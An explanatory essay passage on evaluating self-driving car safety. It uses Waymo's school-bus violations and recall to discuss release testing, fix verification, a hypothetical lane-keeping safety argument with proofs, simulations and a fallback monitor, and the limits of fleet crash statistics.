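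The 100 million miles were no evidence against this fault, because Waymo completed them before releasing the software that caused it. The fault was also rare enough to slip through a cautious release. The citations span about seven weeks, in which the fleet would have driven some 14 million miles, or 1.2 million miles per citation. Suppose Waymo had first tried the new software on 5% of the fleet. At that rate, there is a 92% chance that the first week would have passed without a citation. (Some incidents didn't lead to citations, so careful monitoring could have done better.)

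The recall report doesn't mention reinforcement learning, and there is no reason to think a norm-bounded attack test would have found the fault. The car slowed or stopped for the bus and then moved off, whereas small changes to pixels or position readings test for a different kind of error. Simulating a bus that stays stopped for a long time seems a more promising test, but the simulation would have had to reproduce whatever made the software treat the car as an obstruction.

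### Whether the fix worked

In late 2025, Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about 19 documented school bus incidents in Austin and asked whether the company had developed a fix. At least five of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo announced a recall in December. It considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

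In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency aims to assess whether the fix was adequate and find the causes of later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo completed the update.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which is based on the agency's filing, points out that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing.

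The fix is hard to judge without that total. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, and the period since then is much longer. If there were 10 incidents in 8 school weeks before the update and 15 in 24 school weeks after it, most would have come afterward even though the weekly rate had halved. The most useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's months without citations are also hard to interpret without this figure, because they include the summer vacation.

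Some later incidents may have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A test of only the driving software would have left out this worker.

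An evaluator can check a fix by reproducing the failure with the old software, then running the same scene and many variations with the new software. Suppose the old software failed in one of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus. If the new software handles 3,000 such encounters without a failure, the evaluator can conclude only that it is probably no worse than the old software. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 30,000 encounters without a failure.

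The variations should include different starting points. Li and colleagues point out that an autopilot that completes a maneuver can't always complete it from every point along the way, though testers often assume it can. A car that waits correctly after a long approach to a bus might still fail if the test begins with the car already beside the bus.

### A safety argument for the lane-keeping agent

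The developer of the lane-keeping agent could claim that, on drives that begin on a dry highway in daylight with intact markings, the car leaves its lane in at most three episodes per million. With 100-second episodes, that is at most about once in 9,000 hours. The claim covers only lane keeping, so avoiding other vehicles would need a separate argument.

The car also has a runtime fallback. A monitor compares the vision system's position estimate with a second sensor's and checks visibility. If it detects a problem, a simpler controller takes over and stops the car on the shoulder. The evidence below is invented.

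| Situation | Share of episodes | Evidence | Upper limit on lane departures per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every disturbance within the specification | Nearly all | Proof that the worst-case return is 1,000 | 0 |
| Sensor noise or faults beyond the specification | 1 in 600 | 3,000 simulated episodes, no departures | 1.7 |
| Fog, glare, worn markings or a slippery road during the drive | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated episodes; the fallback always stopped the car safely | 1.0 |
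| Total | | | 2.7 |

Each of the two simulation results gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one limit is too low is up to 10%. The shares of episodes are also estimates, and the developer should check them against recorded drives.

The evaluator has also run 2,000 learned attackers, and none pushed the car out of its lane. If the proof is valid, this result adds nothing to the total. The attacks are still a useful check on the first row if they ran in a more detailed simulator than the model used in the proof, because any successful attack would then have revealed an error in the model or the verifier.

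The fallback has to act quickly. A car 1.9 m wide, centered in a lane 3.6 m wide, has 0.85 m on each side. If a fault turns the car 3° off course at 30 m/s, it moves sideways at 1.6 m/s and reaches the lane line in about half a second. The simulations must include the time the monitor needs to detect the problem. The developer should also count false alarms, because an unnecessary stop on a highway shoulder is dangerous.

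### How the argument can fail

A wide gap between the certified floor and the lowest return under attack removes the support for the first row. Suppose the verifier's boxes grow so fast that it can prove the car stays in its lane for only the first 5 seconds. The certified floor is then 50 points, while the lowest return under attack is still 1,000. The failed attacks don't rule out returns in that 950-point gap. If the evaluator has only 3,000 ordinary simulated episodes to replace the proof, the limit for the first row rises from 0 to 1,000 per million, more than 300 times the target.

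The developer could fix this without a proof by simulating 3 million ordinary episodes. If none ended in a departure, those episodes would cover the first two rows with a limit of one per million. They amount to about 83,000 hours of driving, but a simulator running at ten times real speed on each of 100 processor cores would finish in three and a half days.

A worst-case proof is therefore not always necessary, even for a demanding safety target. But the simulations rely on a correct model of how sensor errors occur, whereas the proof covers every error pattern within the limits. The proof is most useful when the developer can't predict how often each pattern will occur.

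An unrealistic error budget can undermine the safety argument even if the proof is correct. Suppose recorded drives show that the vision system's error reaches 25 cm in 2% of episodes, when the car is on pale concrete in low sun. A proof for errors up to 10 cm doesn't cover those episodes, which make up 20,000 of every million, and the developer has no evidence that the car is safe in them unless the fallback detects the problem.

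A budget that is too large causes the opposite mistake. If the position reading could be wrong by 1 m at every step, a car that appears centered could already be over the line, and no policy that relied on this reading could pass. Li and colleagues use "false rejection" for failing a vehicle on a test it could not have passed.

A software update can make any of the evidence out of date. What the evaluator has to repeat depends on the change.

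| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New policy weights | The proof, the simulations and the attacks, with newly trained attackers |
| New vision software | Measurements of its errors, and the fallback tests; the proof still holds if the errors stay within the old limits |
| New tires, brakes or steering | Measurements of the car's motion, then the proof if the old model no longer fits |
| New monitor or fallback controller | The fallback tests, including false alarms |
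| New roads or a new climate | The estimated share of episodes in each row, and the error limits |

After any of these changes, the evaluator should also test the whole system again. Waymo's August release changed the prediction software, but the failure came from how the new predictions affected an older feature. A test of either part alone could have missed it.

### The case for fleet statistics

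A regulator could instead judge a fleet by its record on the road, which reflects everything that a specification leaves out, such as remote workers who give wrong answers. This does not require anyone to choose a norm or a budget, and it allows a direct comparison with human drivers. When Waymo announced its recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. However, five other vehicles also passed the school bus in the January incident, so human drivers are not a demanding standard in this situation.

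Requiring proofs could also lead to more deaths. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of autopilots. If regulators waited for such guarantees, people would keep driving even if a self-driving fleet would crash much less often.

This is a good argument against making a proof of the whole system a condition of deployment, but a weaker one for relying on fleet statistics alone, because the record doesn't exist until the public has been exposed to the risk. The record also builds up slowly for the most serious outcomes. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. At two million miles a week, that takes almost two and a half years, and the developer would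 probably update the software many times in that period.

Overall crash rates can also hide a serious weakness in one uncommon situation. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries and its violations near school buses can both be real. And while human drivers make their own separate mistakes, a single release can put the same fault into thousands of cars at once. (A single update can also fix it in all of them, if the remedy works.)

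Past driving is an even poorer guide to deliberate attacks, just as KataGo's record against ordinary players did not reveal its weakness. If someone found an easy way to mislead a fleet's cameras, failures caused by attacks could suddenly become more frequent.

Fleet data can, however, test the assumptions of a safety argument long before there are enough miles to measure deaths. If sensor errors exceed the lane-keeping specification in one episode in 600, then 6,000 episodes, or about 167 hours of driving, should contain about 10 such cases. If they contain 40, the error model is wrong, and the developer can find this out from one car driving continuously for a week.
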